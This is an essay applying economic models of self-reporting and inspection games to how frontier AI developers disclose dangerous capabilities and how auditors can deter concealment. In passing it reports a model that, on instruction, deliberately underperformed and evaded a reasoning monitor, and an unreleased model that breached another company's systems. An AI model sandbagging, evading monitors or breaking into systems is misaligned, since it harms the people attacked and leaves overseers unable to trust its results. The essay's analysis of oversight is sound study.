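# Economic models of self-reporting and inspection applied to disclosure of AI capabilities

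## What a developer knows about its model and what a regulator can see

Economic models of self-reporting and inspection describe when a party will truthfully disclose private information. Disclosure depends on how likely someone is to check, what happens to a party caught concealing information, and how the authority treats those who come forward voluntarily. Economists have applied these models to taxpayers, polluters and firms under safety regulation. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, and the results can oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

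### Testing a model against a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards, delay or notice. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares these policies and finds thresholds in nine. Most of the thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and they usually describe what somebody could do with the model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, is the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

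No test measures that directly, so developers run substitute tests and then make a judgement. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

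OpenAI's testers first asked Astra to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and it scored 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), prior exposure to old flaws may have inflated that score, so the testers assembled a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September that the model had reached it (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

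The threshold finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to plan to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at launch. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and says that new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost and delay had another cause, because a two-week pause in training followed a security breach by a different OpenAI model. The company did not separate the cost of the breach from the cost of the threshold finding.

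The company that tests a model decides what the result is and also pays for what follows from it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination". Anthropic aims for regular outside review. Unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for more, however, it commits to such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research. Whether review is required therefore depends partly on the finding that the reviewers would check. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Honest experts could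 disagree about a borderline case, and a developer that faces a large bill if its model is past the threshold has a reason to prefer the finding that it is not.

### Four things that can go missing from a report

A regulator or a reader sees the capability report, which is the developer's statement of what its model can do and whether the model crosses a threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". A developer could hide four things, and each leaves different evidence.

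A developer could hide a **test result** by withholding it or presenting it favorably. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a warning line at 80%, the experts' own score. Astra scored 63%, largely because it refused to answer many questions. If refusals count as correct answers, the score is 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as High in biology. A developer that published only the lower figure would have said nothing false, but its readers would have wrongly placed the model below the warning line. An auditor with access could still find a hidden result, because it remains in logs and in the memory of staff.

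A developer could test its model with **weak elicitation**. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into bringing out a model's full ability, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives careful prompting and access to outside tools as examples. Computing power also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with far larger budgets of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) than usual. On several benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well past the budgets at which published evaluations normally stop.

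The token budget a tester chooses can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that a leading model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a policy set a threshold at 8 hours, the same model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration.

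Weak elicitation is also the easiest of the four to excuse. Small testing budgets cost less and have been standard practice, so an auditor who gets a higher score with more computing power has shown that the reported score was too low, but not that the developer meant it to be. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to elicit full capabilities. Even a thorough tester cannot guarantee that it has found the most a model can do, and OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound.

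A third possibility is that the developer **never ran the test**. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run it, which leaves no result to leak or subpoena. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of testing in nine of the twelve policies. An auditor can spot a missing test only by comparing the tests a developer ran with a list of those it should have run, so someone must first write that list. Gaps in testing also have innocent causes. AISI could not complete part of its own assessment of how easily overseers can monitor Astra, and testing time was limited. OpenAI reported that limitation in the system card.

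Last, a developer could hide an **incident**, meaning something a model did rather than something it could do. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). An outside victim like Hugging Face may notice an incident and disclose it, but a near miss inside the developer's own network has no outside witness. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists near misses among the things developers should report, along with test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

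The argument so far assumes that the developer knows its model's true capabilities, but it may not, for example if the model underperforms on tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it underperforms unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. The developer therefore has only an estimate of its model's capabilities, which is better than the regulator's but may be wrong.

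### Why the economics of law enforcement bears on the problem

Governments have built much of their oversight of AI on developers' own accounts. Company safety policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use, but lets them define those thresholds. *AI Model Registries* (2024) noted that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, including the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation, and concluded that a registry without consequences for non-compliance may be neither accurate nor useful. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries.

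For decades, economists have studied how regulators can check what firms report about themselves, and some of their tools have now been applied to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contains a model in which audits and fines both raise spending on safety but lower profits and may slow adoption. The model addresses how much firms invest in safety, which is related to the question of what they disclose.

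The starting point for the whole field is a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, place at the head of the modern literature. A person deciding whether to break a rule weighs the penalty by the chance of incurring it:

0.2 × 100 = 20

The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. A penalty of 100 with probability 0.2 gives an expected sanction of 20, so it deters like a certain penalty of 20. A penalty of 200 with probability 0.1 gives the same expected sanction, but the authority needs to catch only half as many offenders. Becker therefore favoured high fines and infrequent detection, because fines cost little to impose and inspectors are expensive. The two penalties deter exactly equally only if the offender is indifferent to risk and can pay the larger fine. Deterrence also depends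 on the odds people believe they face, which may differ from the true ones.

The standard theory begins with a harmful act. Someone who pollutes a river, for example, gains by it and risks a fine. Applying the theory to capability reports takes some care, because possessing a capability is not an offence. OpenAI broke no rule by building a model at its Critical level, and it released that model, with safeguards, two days after announcing the finding. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous capability is therefore not admitting to wrongdoing, and the consequences it faces are mostly safeguards, delay and lost sales.

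In the ordinary theory, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, an authority can induce offenders to report themselves by lowering their fine. For a developer, there may be no fine to lower. The regulator could instead lighten the burden that follows disclosure, but much of that burden consists of the precautions that the threshold is meant to trigger.

A closer parallel in the same survey is the offender who claims to be too poor to pay a fine. Being rich is legal, but it costs the offender money once the authority knows about it, so the offender has a motive to understate their wealth. The authority must decide whether to audit the claim and how severely to punish a false one. A developer with a dangerous model is in much the same position, with a motive to understate what the model can do.

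### The quantities and a running example

Five quantities describe the developer's situation. The example gives money in millions of dollars and uses round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, not to estimate any company's costs.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | burden | cost of being judged above a threshold: safeguards, delay, lost sales | 100 |
| r | reporting charge | any fine, investigation or bad publicity that an honest report itself brings, on top of K | varies |
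| S | concealment sanction | penalty on discovery of a false or missing report | 300 |
| p | audit probability | chance that an outside party checks a given report | varies |
| d | detection accuracy | chance that an audit of an understated report reveals the understatement | varies |

If a developer's tests show that its new model is above the capability threshold and it reports this, it bears K (100) plus r, whatever r may be. If it instead reports that the model is safely below the threshold, it avoids both for now but risks S (300). A finding of high capability may also advertise the product, in which case K is the cost net of that gain.

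An understatement is discovered only if an audit takes place (probability p) and succeeds (probability d), so the chance of discovery is p × d. If an auditor checks half of all reports and an audit exposes an understatement 80% of the time, that chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With a sanction of 300, the expected sanction is 0.4 × 300 = 120. Whether a developer is better off reporting honestly depends on how this figure compares with the costs of reporting.

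The distinction between p and d matters because money can buy more audits without making any of them better. An auditor who repeats a developer's test on the same small token budget will probably get the same low score. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible. So d may currently be well below 1 when a developer has taken care to understate its model's capabilities.

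An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each developer's best choice given what the auditor does, and the auditor also has no reason to change its behaviour.

Suppose every developer reports honestly because audits are frequent. The audits then cost money and turn up nothing, so an auditor free to choose would be tempted to cut them. Once developers noticed, some would have a reason to report less honestly. Commitment is an auditor's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rate and keep to it even when it expects to find nothing. A law that fixed the number of audits each year and funded them would provide a good deal of commitment, but a press release promising vigilance would provide very little, because the auditor could quietly drop the promise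 once the audits came back clean.

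## When reporting costs less than concealing

In Becker's theory, an offender breaks a rule and waits to see whether anyone notices, but real offenders can also confess. Firms report their own chemical spills and safety violations, and drivers report accidents they have caused. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added this option to the theory and worked out how an authority should treat those who use it. Their 1991 working paper covers some points at greater length.

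### The one-act model

Suppose factories can save money by dumping waste in a river. The saving varies by factory, but each act of dumping does the same harm. An authority inspects each factory with probability p, and an inspection always reveals whether the factory dumped. A factory found to have dumped pays a sanction S. A factory that is indifferent to risk will dump if it saves at least p × S.

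Now let a factory confess, pay a fixed charge r and avoid inspection. There is no burden K in this model, so r is the whole cost of confessing. A factory that has dumped compares a certain r with an uncertain S, and it reports if and only if

r ≤ p × S

If p is 0.1 and S is 300, the factory will confess for any charge up to 30. (The model assumes that someone who is exactly indifferent tells the truth.)

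If the charge for confessing is exactly 30, dumping costs a factory 30 on average whether or not it can confess. The same factories therefore dump as before, but the authority no longer has to inspect the ones that confess. If 200 out of 1,000 factories dump, a 10% inspection rate means about 100 inspections without self-reporting and about 80 if all 200 confess.

Any charge other than 30 is worse. Above 30, no factory confesses, and the authority has to make 100 inspections again. At 20, they all confess, but they would still confess if the authority inspected only one factory in 15, so some of the inspections are unnecessary.

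Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the sanction on discovery should be as high as possible. Part of their reasoning comes from Becker. Doubling the sanction to 600 lets the authority inspect half as often and still charge 30 for a confession. Self-reporting also weakens the usual objection to very large fines, that they expose people to risks they would pay to avoid. If every guilty factory confesses, none pays the large fine.

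They also show that with self-reporting, some inspection is always worth its cost. Without it, inspections can be so expensive that the authority does better to tolerate the harm. Take 1,000 factories whose savings from dumping are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. Each act of dumping does harm of 200, the sanction is 300 and an inspection costs 80. If the authority raises the probability of inspection from zero to 1%, the expected sanction becomes 3, which deters the three factories that would save less than 3 by dumping. This prevents harm of 600, and the three factories forgo about 5 in total savings.

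Without self-reporting, the authority has to inspect 1% of the 1,000 factories, which costs 800, so the policy loses money. With self-reporting, 997 factories confess and pay 3 each. The authority then inspects each of the remaining three with 1% probability, at an average total cost of 2.40. In general, the first small increase in p is worth S × h × f(0) per factory, where h is the harm and f(0) is the density of factories that gain almost nothing by dumping. Without self-reporting, the authority must subtract the full cost of an inspection from this, but with self-reporting it subtracts nothing at p = 0, because everyone who might need inspecting has already confessed.

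In this model, the best inspection rate can be higher or lower with self-reporting than without it, depending on how the gains from the harmful act are distributed. The model also assumes that the authority can commit to an inspection rate, an assumption that inspection games drop.

One extension that matters for capability reports allows for inspections that sometimes miss a guilty party. The condition for confessing becomes r ≤ p × d × S, where d is the detection accuracy. A lower d makes enforcement more expensive, but Kaplow and Shavell point out that it makes self-reporting relatively more valuable, because the authority has to inspect more often to deter anyone and so saves more from each confession.

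The other extension concerns risk-averse offenders, who will pay more than the expected sanction to avoid the risk. The authority can therefore set the charge somewhat above p × S and still get confessions. The working paper shows that the government then carries out fewer inspections and collects more money, while offenders are no worse off. A developer that would find a public scandal ruinous might come forward on terms that a developer indifferent to risk would refuse.

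### Adapting the model to capability reports

Kaplow and Shavell wrote about harmful acts, but a dangerous capability is not an offence. The model below therefore adapts theirs, mainly by adding the burden K.

A developer with such a model can report it honestly, at a cost of K + r. If it understates the model's capabilities and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If an audit exposes the understatement, which happens with probability p × d, the developer bears the burden after all and pays the concealment sanction as well, a total of K + S. The expected cost of concealment is p × d × (K + S), so honesty is the cheaper course when

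p × d ≥ (K + r) / (K + S)

In the running example, K is 100 and S is 300. With no reporting charge, the chance of discovery has to be at least 100/(100 + 300), or 0.25, for reporting to cost no more than concealing. If the chance is 0.4, as in the earlier example, concealing costs 160 on average and reporting costs 100.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for AI agents that submit reasoning for another party to audit. An agent gains V if a non-compliant proposal gets through and loses L if an audit catches it. When true and false reports cost the same to prepare, the agent does better by being honest if the chance of detection is at least V / (V + L). This is the formula above with r = 0, K = V and S = L.

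The table shows how the requirement changes with the terms the regulator offers. The last two columns convert this requirement into the share of reports an auditor must check, for an accurate audit and for a poor one.

| Terms | Calculation | Required p × d | Audit rate if d = 0.8 | Audit rate if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting charge | 100 / 400 | 0.25 | 31% | 83% |
| An honest report brings an investigation costing 40 | 140 / 400 | 0.35 | 44% | impossible |
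| Volunteers bear half the burden | 50 / 400 | 0.125 | 16% | 42% |
| A concealer, once caught, escapes K | 100 / 300 | 0.33 | 42% | impossible |

"Impossible" means that even auditing every report would not deter understatement. If audits expose only 30% of understatements, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 0.3, however many reports the regulator audits. It then has to improve the audits, raise the sanction or reduce what developers lose by reporting honestly.

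An investigation that costs an honest developer 40 raises the required audit rate by two fifths. A regulator may have good reasons to scrutinise a company that has just announced a dangerous model. But if the scrutiny falls mainly on developers that report high capabilities, it discourages honest reporting, and the regulator has to compensate by auditing developers that report low capabilities more often.

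Halving the burden for volunteers halves the requirement. A regulator could give volunteers a faster review, less paperwork or more confidentiality at little risk to the public, but it could not waive the monitoring of dangerous uses without defeating the threshold's purpose. How far leniency can go therefore depends on how much of K is protective, and no published figures separate that part from the rest.

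The last row describes a concealer that is caught too late. Much of the burden is delay and lost sales around a launch. If an audit exposes the understatement a year later, after the developer has sold the model and replaced it, there may be nothing left to delay. The developer then loses only S. To bring the requirement back to 0.25, the regulator would have to raise the sanction from 300 to 400 or complete its audits before launch.

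The required chance of discovery also rises with the burden. If K is 500 and the sanction stays at 300, it goes from 0.25 to 0.625. A flat fine therefore deters concealment least for the models whose safeguards and delays cost the most, and these may well be the most dangerous ones. A sanction of three times the burden would keep the required chance at 0.25 for any burden.

Each developer also makes this comparison using its own estimate of its chance of discovery. One reason Kaplow and Shavell give for some real offenders' silence is that they know their circumstances make detection unlikely. A developer that has kept few records of its best test results might put its chance at 0.1 even if the industry average is 0.4, in which case it will conceal while its competitors report.

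### What an early report is worth

Arun Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* came out in 1993, shortly before Kaplow and Shavell published on self-reporting, and the two projects began independently. According to Rablen and Samuel's *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (2021), both show that an authority can get the same level of compliance for less money if offenders report themselves.

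Malik studies stochastic pollution, which depends partly on chance. A firm chooses how careful to be, but it can't choose whether a valve fails. This fits AI development better than deliberate dumping does, since a developer chooses how to train a model without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. Chance does not change the reporting decision because, as Kaplow and Shavell show, the firm still compares r with p × S once the harm has occurred.

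Self-reporting reduces inspection costs but raises handling costs, because the authority has to process all offenders rather than only those it catches. Suppose the probability of inspection, p, is 0.1, an inspection costs 80 and handling a case costs 10. Each self-report then saves an average of 8 in inspections but adds 9 in handling, because nine times out of ten the offender would not have been caught. Kaplow and Shavell use this trade-off to explain why nobody reports their own illegal left turns. There are few frontier developers and auditing one is a major undertaking, so self-reporting of capabilities probably saves more in inspections than it adds in handling.

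Self-reporting may do more good by getting harm cleaned up than by saving on audits. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) looks at harm that can still be cleaned up afterwards. Firms that report always clean up, whereas firms that do not report clean up only when the authority catches them. For a capability report, the equivalent of cleaning up is adding the safeguards the model should have had. If all developers are in the position of the running example and the chance of discovery is 0.2, they all conceal, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.25. Auditors then expose one in five of the understated models, perhaps months after release, and the rest never get the required safeguards. Raising the chance of discovery to 0.25 would bring every model under safeguards from the start.

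In 2001 Innes added spending on avoiding detection to the model. A firm that plans to hide a violation may spend money to hide it well, which is pure waste from society's point of view. It has no reason to spend that money if it plans to report the violation. Rablen and Samuel therefore count reducing this waste as another advantage of self-reporting.

Avoidance also makes it harder to get developers to report honestly. In the example with an audit rate of 0.4 and a detection accuracy of 0.8, concealment costs 0.32 × 400 = 128, so a developer should report. But suppose the developer can spend 20 to move its most revealing tests to a contractor and keep thin records, which cuts the detection accuracy to 0.4. Concealment now costs 20 + 0.16 × 400 = 84, and the developer conceals. To restore honest reporting, the regulator would have to audit half of all reports, compared with 31% if developers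 couldn't hide anything. The relevant value of d is therefore the detection accuracy that remains after the developer has done its best to lower it.

Most of this work assumes many small firms. Rablen and Samuel model an oligopoly, an industry with a few large firms, which is closer to frontier AI. Self-reporting still makes society better off in their model, but it does not always make firms more careful. If audits cost the same for firms of any size and the industry is concentrated enough, the best policy with self-reporting leads to fewer audits and less effort by firms to prevent harm than the best policy without it. If audits cost more for larger firms, the result reverses, and firms in concentrated industries take more care. Large AI developers have more models and staff to examine, which suggests that auditing them would cost more, but nobody has measured how much more.

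#### Investigations and the standard of proof

The models so far involve an authority that examines firms without knowing whether a harmful act has occurred. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish this from an investigation, in which the authority knows of a harmful act and is looking for whoever did it. A confession is worth more in an investigation because it ends the search. If a company finds that an unidentified AI agent has broken into its systems, the company and the authorities it calls know about the break-in but not who is responsible. An admission from the responsible developer would spare every other developer an inquiry.

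The discount for confessing should depend on how much evidence investigators already have. It equals S × (1 − p), where S is the sanction and p is the chance of identifying the offender without a confession. With a sanction of 300 and a 10% chance of identification, the discount should be 270, so a developer that confesses pays 30. If a whistleblower's documents raise the chance to 80%, the discount should shrink to 60. A fixed discount would either be too small at the beginning to bring anyone forward or so large later on that a developer could safely wait until investigators were close to identifying it.

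A regulator may find an understatement that it cannot prove. Heiko Gerlach's *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (2013) examines self-reporting together with the standard of proof. In the adapted condition, the standard of proof affects d. Suppose that an audit has an 80% chance of showing that a developer's test score was too low, but only a 30% chance of showing that the developer knew it. If the sanction applies to any report that is too low, the regulator has to audit 31% of reports. If it applies only to deliberate understatement, the regulator has to audit 83%. Weak elicitation is easy to excuse as ordinary practice, so showing that the developer knew could be much harder than showing that the score was too low.

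A lower standard of proof increases the risk of false findings of guilt. Kaplow and Shavell note that if a scheme works perfectly except for occasional errors of this kind, everyone it punishes for false reporting is innocent, because all the guilty have confessed. An inspector can often settle a pollution case by measurement, but whether a model crosses a capability threshold is partly a matter of judgement, and an auditor with a larger testing budget may reach a different conclusion in good faith. A very large sanction combined with a low standard of proof would fall on developers that honestly believed their models were safe. This is a reason to set the sanction below the maximum, or to reserve the maximum for cases with evidence of intent and accept the higher audit rate.

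### Where penalties and leniency run out

A sanction can be raised only as far as the offender can pay. Kaplow and Shavell suggest treating the offender's wealth as the maximum, while Rablen and Samuel assume that firms can always pay. A young AI company might not be able to. If discovery can cost a developer no more than 150 in total because it has nothing else to lose, the required probability of discovery in the running example rises from 0.25 to 100/150, or about 0.67. With a detection accuracy of 0.6, no audit rate would be high enough, since even auditing every time would give a probability of only 0.6.

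Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This could help by securing money that a company might otherwise spend before being fined. It helps less if the company was already too poor to pay the fine, unless an investor or insurer puts up the deposit and loses it if the company lies.

Sanctions can also apply to individuals. Under the American law on hazardous substances, a person who fails to report a release can be imprisoned, in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Kaplow and Shavell argue that such a threat lets the authority inspect less often and costs society nothing as long as everyone reports. Their argument assumes that audits are accurate, and it is weaker where an honest mistake can look like concealment.

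A legal cap on sanctions weakens deterrence in the same way as a developer's inability to pay, even if the developer is rich. Suppose the law limits the sanction to 10, reporting imposes a burden of 100, and a developer caught concealing bears both. The chance of discovery must then be at least 100/110, or about 0.91, to make reporting no more costly than concealing. If a caught concealer escapes the burden, it loses only 10, and even certain discovery would not make it report honestly. In general, auditing cannot produce honest reports if being caught costs less than reporting. Lost contracts and investors' lawsuits may add to a small legal penalty, but the regulator does not control them.

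A regulator that can't raise the cost of concealment can lower the cost of reporting. But leniency also makes the violation itself less costly. In the river example, every factory that dumped would still confess if the charge for confessing were 10 instead of 30, though factories that save between 10 and 30 by dumping would no longer be deterred.

For AI, this concern applies most clearly to incidents. Suppose a developer's carelessness could let a model break out of its test environment, and a hidden incident carries an expected sanction of 75. If self-reporting costs 60, the developer will report an incident, and beforehand it will spend up to 60 to prevent one. Under a full amnesty it will also report, but it will have no legal reason to spend anything on prevention. It may still have other reasons, such as avoiding damage to its own systems.

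The concern is weaker for capabilities. A regulator may want to deter developers only from releasing capable models without safeguards, not from building them, and in that case setting r at zero does little harm. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) model pollution regulation where firms must report their own emissions and the regulator can enforce the standard. Under plausible conditions, lower fines for violations even raise compliance in their model, because a firm that expects a small fine is more willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then order it to stop. A capability report works in much the same way, since its purpose is to trigger safeguards.

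Disclosure can also be useful in itself, as *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* assumes for harmful emissions. A government that learns early of a model with new cyberattack abilities can warn the operators of vulnerable systems, whatever the developer does next. The more valuable such warnings are, the stronger the case for keeping developers' reporting costs low.

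The charge could even be negative, making it a reward. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes work by Peng Sun of Duke University, who found that paying firms to disclose violations could be cheaper and more effective than inspecting them more often, with payments that decline between inspections. A reward of 40 would lower the requirement in the running example to 60/400, or 0.15. Paying companies for building something dangerous would be hard to defend politically, and a large enough reward would start to encourage them to build it.

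Most proposals for AI have targeted r. Kolt and colleagues favour protecting developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. Brundage and colleagues describe a more conditional safe harbour, which would reduce or waive penalties for a company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Serious or bad-faith cases could be excluded. Because of the duty to correct, the developer would still bear the protective part of K even if the safe harbour removed the penalty for coming forward.

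People within a company also have different interests. An employee might hide a bad test result from managers to keep a launch on schedule. Angelucci and Han study corporate crime by employees and find that the authority should partly reduce the sanction for an employer that reports its staff but punish those employees in full. This raises the penalty an employee can expect for keeping quiet. Employees who confess should have a separate scheme, under which their employer also gets a partial amnesty. Existing corporate schemes in the United States and Europe often also shield employees when their company reports, which weakens each employee's reason to come forward first.

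## Inspection games between developers and auditors

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority commits to an inspection rate in advance. Many auditors can't do that. They decide case by case whether an audit is worth the money, and the companies they oversee know it. Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they would gain by breaking.

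### The two-by-two game

Suppose every new model from a group of developers is above a capability threshold, and the auditor suspects this but can't prove it without an audit. Each developer either reports honestly or conceals. The auditor decides whether to audit before seeing the report. An audit costs c = 2 and always exposes a false report. If a developer conceals and the auditor doesn't audit, the auditor loses L = 20, which could represent public harm or the blame that follows. The developer's figures come from the running example, with K = 100, S = 300 and no reporting charge.

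| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports honestly | developer −100, auditor −2 | developer −100, auditor 0 |
| Developer conceals | developer −400, auditor −2 | developer 0, auditor −20 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because an auditor who expects honesty gains by not auditing, and a developer who expects no audit gains by concealing. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

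The auditor's payoffs determine how often developers conceal. An audit costs 2 whatever the developer has done. Skipping it costs 20 if the developer has concealed, so with a concealment probability of q it costs 20q on average. The two are equal when

q = c / L = 2 / 20 = 0.10

If developers concealed more often than this, the auditor would audit every time, and if they concealed less often, it would never audit.

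The developer's payoffs determine the audit rate in the same way. The developer is indifferent at the minimum chance of discovery from the adapted Kaplow and Shavell model:

p = K / (K + S) = 100 / 400 = 0.25

In that model, an audit probability of 0.25 was enough to make every developer honest. Here, one report in ten is false and three quarters of the false reports escape an audit, so 7.5% of these AI models reach the market because of an undiscovered false report. The 10% can describe an industry in which one developer in ten conceals and outsiders can't tell which, so no developer has to choose at random.

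The result is sensitive to how suspicious the auditor is. If only half of all models were above the threshold, half of all audits would be wasted from the start, and developers with dangerous models could conceal 20% of the time before audits paid for themselves. If fewer than one model in ten were above it, the auditor would never audit and every such developer would conceal. (An auditor that reads the reports first can do better by concentrating on those that claim low capabilities.)

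Poor audits also lead to more concealment, because they prevent less harm for the same money. If an audit exposes only 30% of false reports, the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when q × 0.3 × 20 = 2, so developers conceal a third of the time. The auditor has to check 83% of reports to keep concealment at that rate.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game with the same structure between an AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to check the answers. Their auditor is also penalised for wrongly flagging a good answer. A human auditor could face a similar penalty, such as complaints from an honest company after an audit. If each audit of an honest developer lowers the auditor's payoff by another 3, the concealment rate in the running example rises from 10% to 5/23, or about 22%.

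Agarwal and colleagues also note that the mixed equilibrium is generally unstable when the players adjust their behaviour gradually. They addressed this by repeatedly changing both models' rewards during training, which cut false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. A regulator and a few developers that learn from experience might also swing between lax and strict periods, in which case 10% and 25% would be rough averages at best.

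### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a legislature triples the concealment sanction from 300 to 900. The auditor's costs and losses do not change, so developers still conceal 10% of the time. A developer that is caught now loses 1,000 in total, so the audit rate that leaves it indifferent falls to 100/1,000, or 0.10. With fewer audits and the same rate of concealment, undiscovered concealment rises from 7.5% of models to 9%.

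The sanction deters developers from concealing at first, but the auditor then finds nothing and keeps reducing audits until concealment is worth the risk again. Leniency toward developers who disclose voluntarily has the same effect. If they bear only half the burden, the audit rate falls to 50/400, or 12.5%, and concealment again stays at 10%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in general. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) argues that deciding whether to go out without an umbrella is a problem for decision theory, because the rain does not respond to the decision, whereas a driver who is thinking of speeding faces police who do respond. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and Becker's calculation can be criticized for this because it assumes a fixed chance of detection. *Penalty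 has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. In the running example, halving the cost of an audit to 1 would halve concealment to 5%.

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook criticized Tsebelis's setup of the game in an exchange published as Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990). Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook argued that the game needed more than two players and that Tsebelis's argument contained technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis, and *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reached the same result in two further models, one with more strategies and one in which each side lacks information about the other. Bianco's objection matters most for AI, where the same few developers would deal with the same regulator at every release. The regulator would have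 a reason to keep auditing even when it finds nothing, since a reputation for vigilance would be useful next time.

Another objection is to the assumption that a penalty affects only the offender. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, undeniably so for tax evasion. If the auditor in the running example kept a tenth of every sanction, catching a concealer would be worth 50 to it when S is 300 and 110 when S is 900. Concealment would then fall from 4% to about 1.8% as the sanction rose. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that severity may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

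Raising penalties also reduces concealment when they start out too low for any developer to be honest. With a detection accuracy of 0.3 and a sanction of 200, a concealer who is certain to be audited expects to lose only 0.3 × (200 + 100) = 90. This is less than the burden of 100, so every developer conceals. Raising the sanction to 300 increases the expected loss to 120, and concealment drops from 100% to a third. The paradox applies only to increases beyond that point. Rauhut (2015), among others, tested the prediction in the laboratory in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*.

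The paradox is a concern for a regulator that pays for its own audits, gains nothing from sanctions and can cut back on audits when it sees few signs of trouble. An underfunded public agency fits this description reasonably well, so a law that raises fines without also funding the agency's audits could achieve very little.

### What commitment changes

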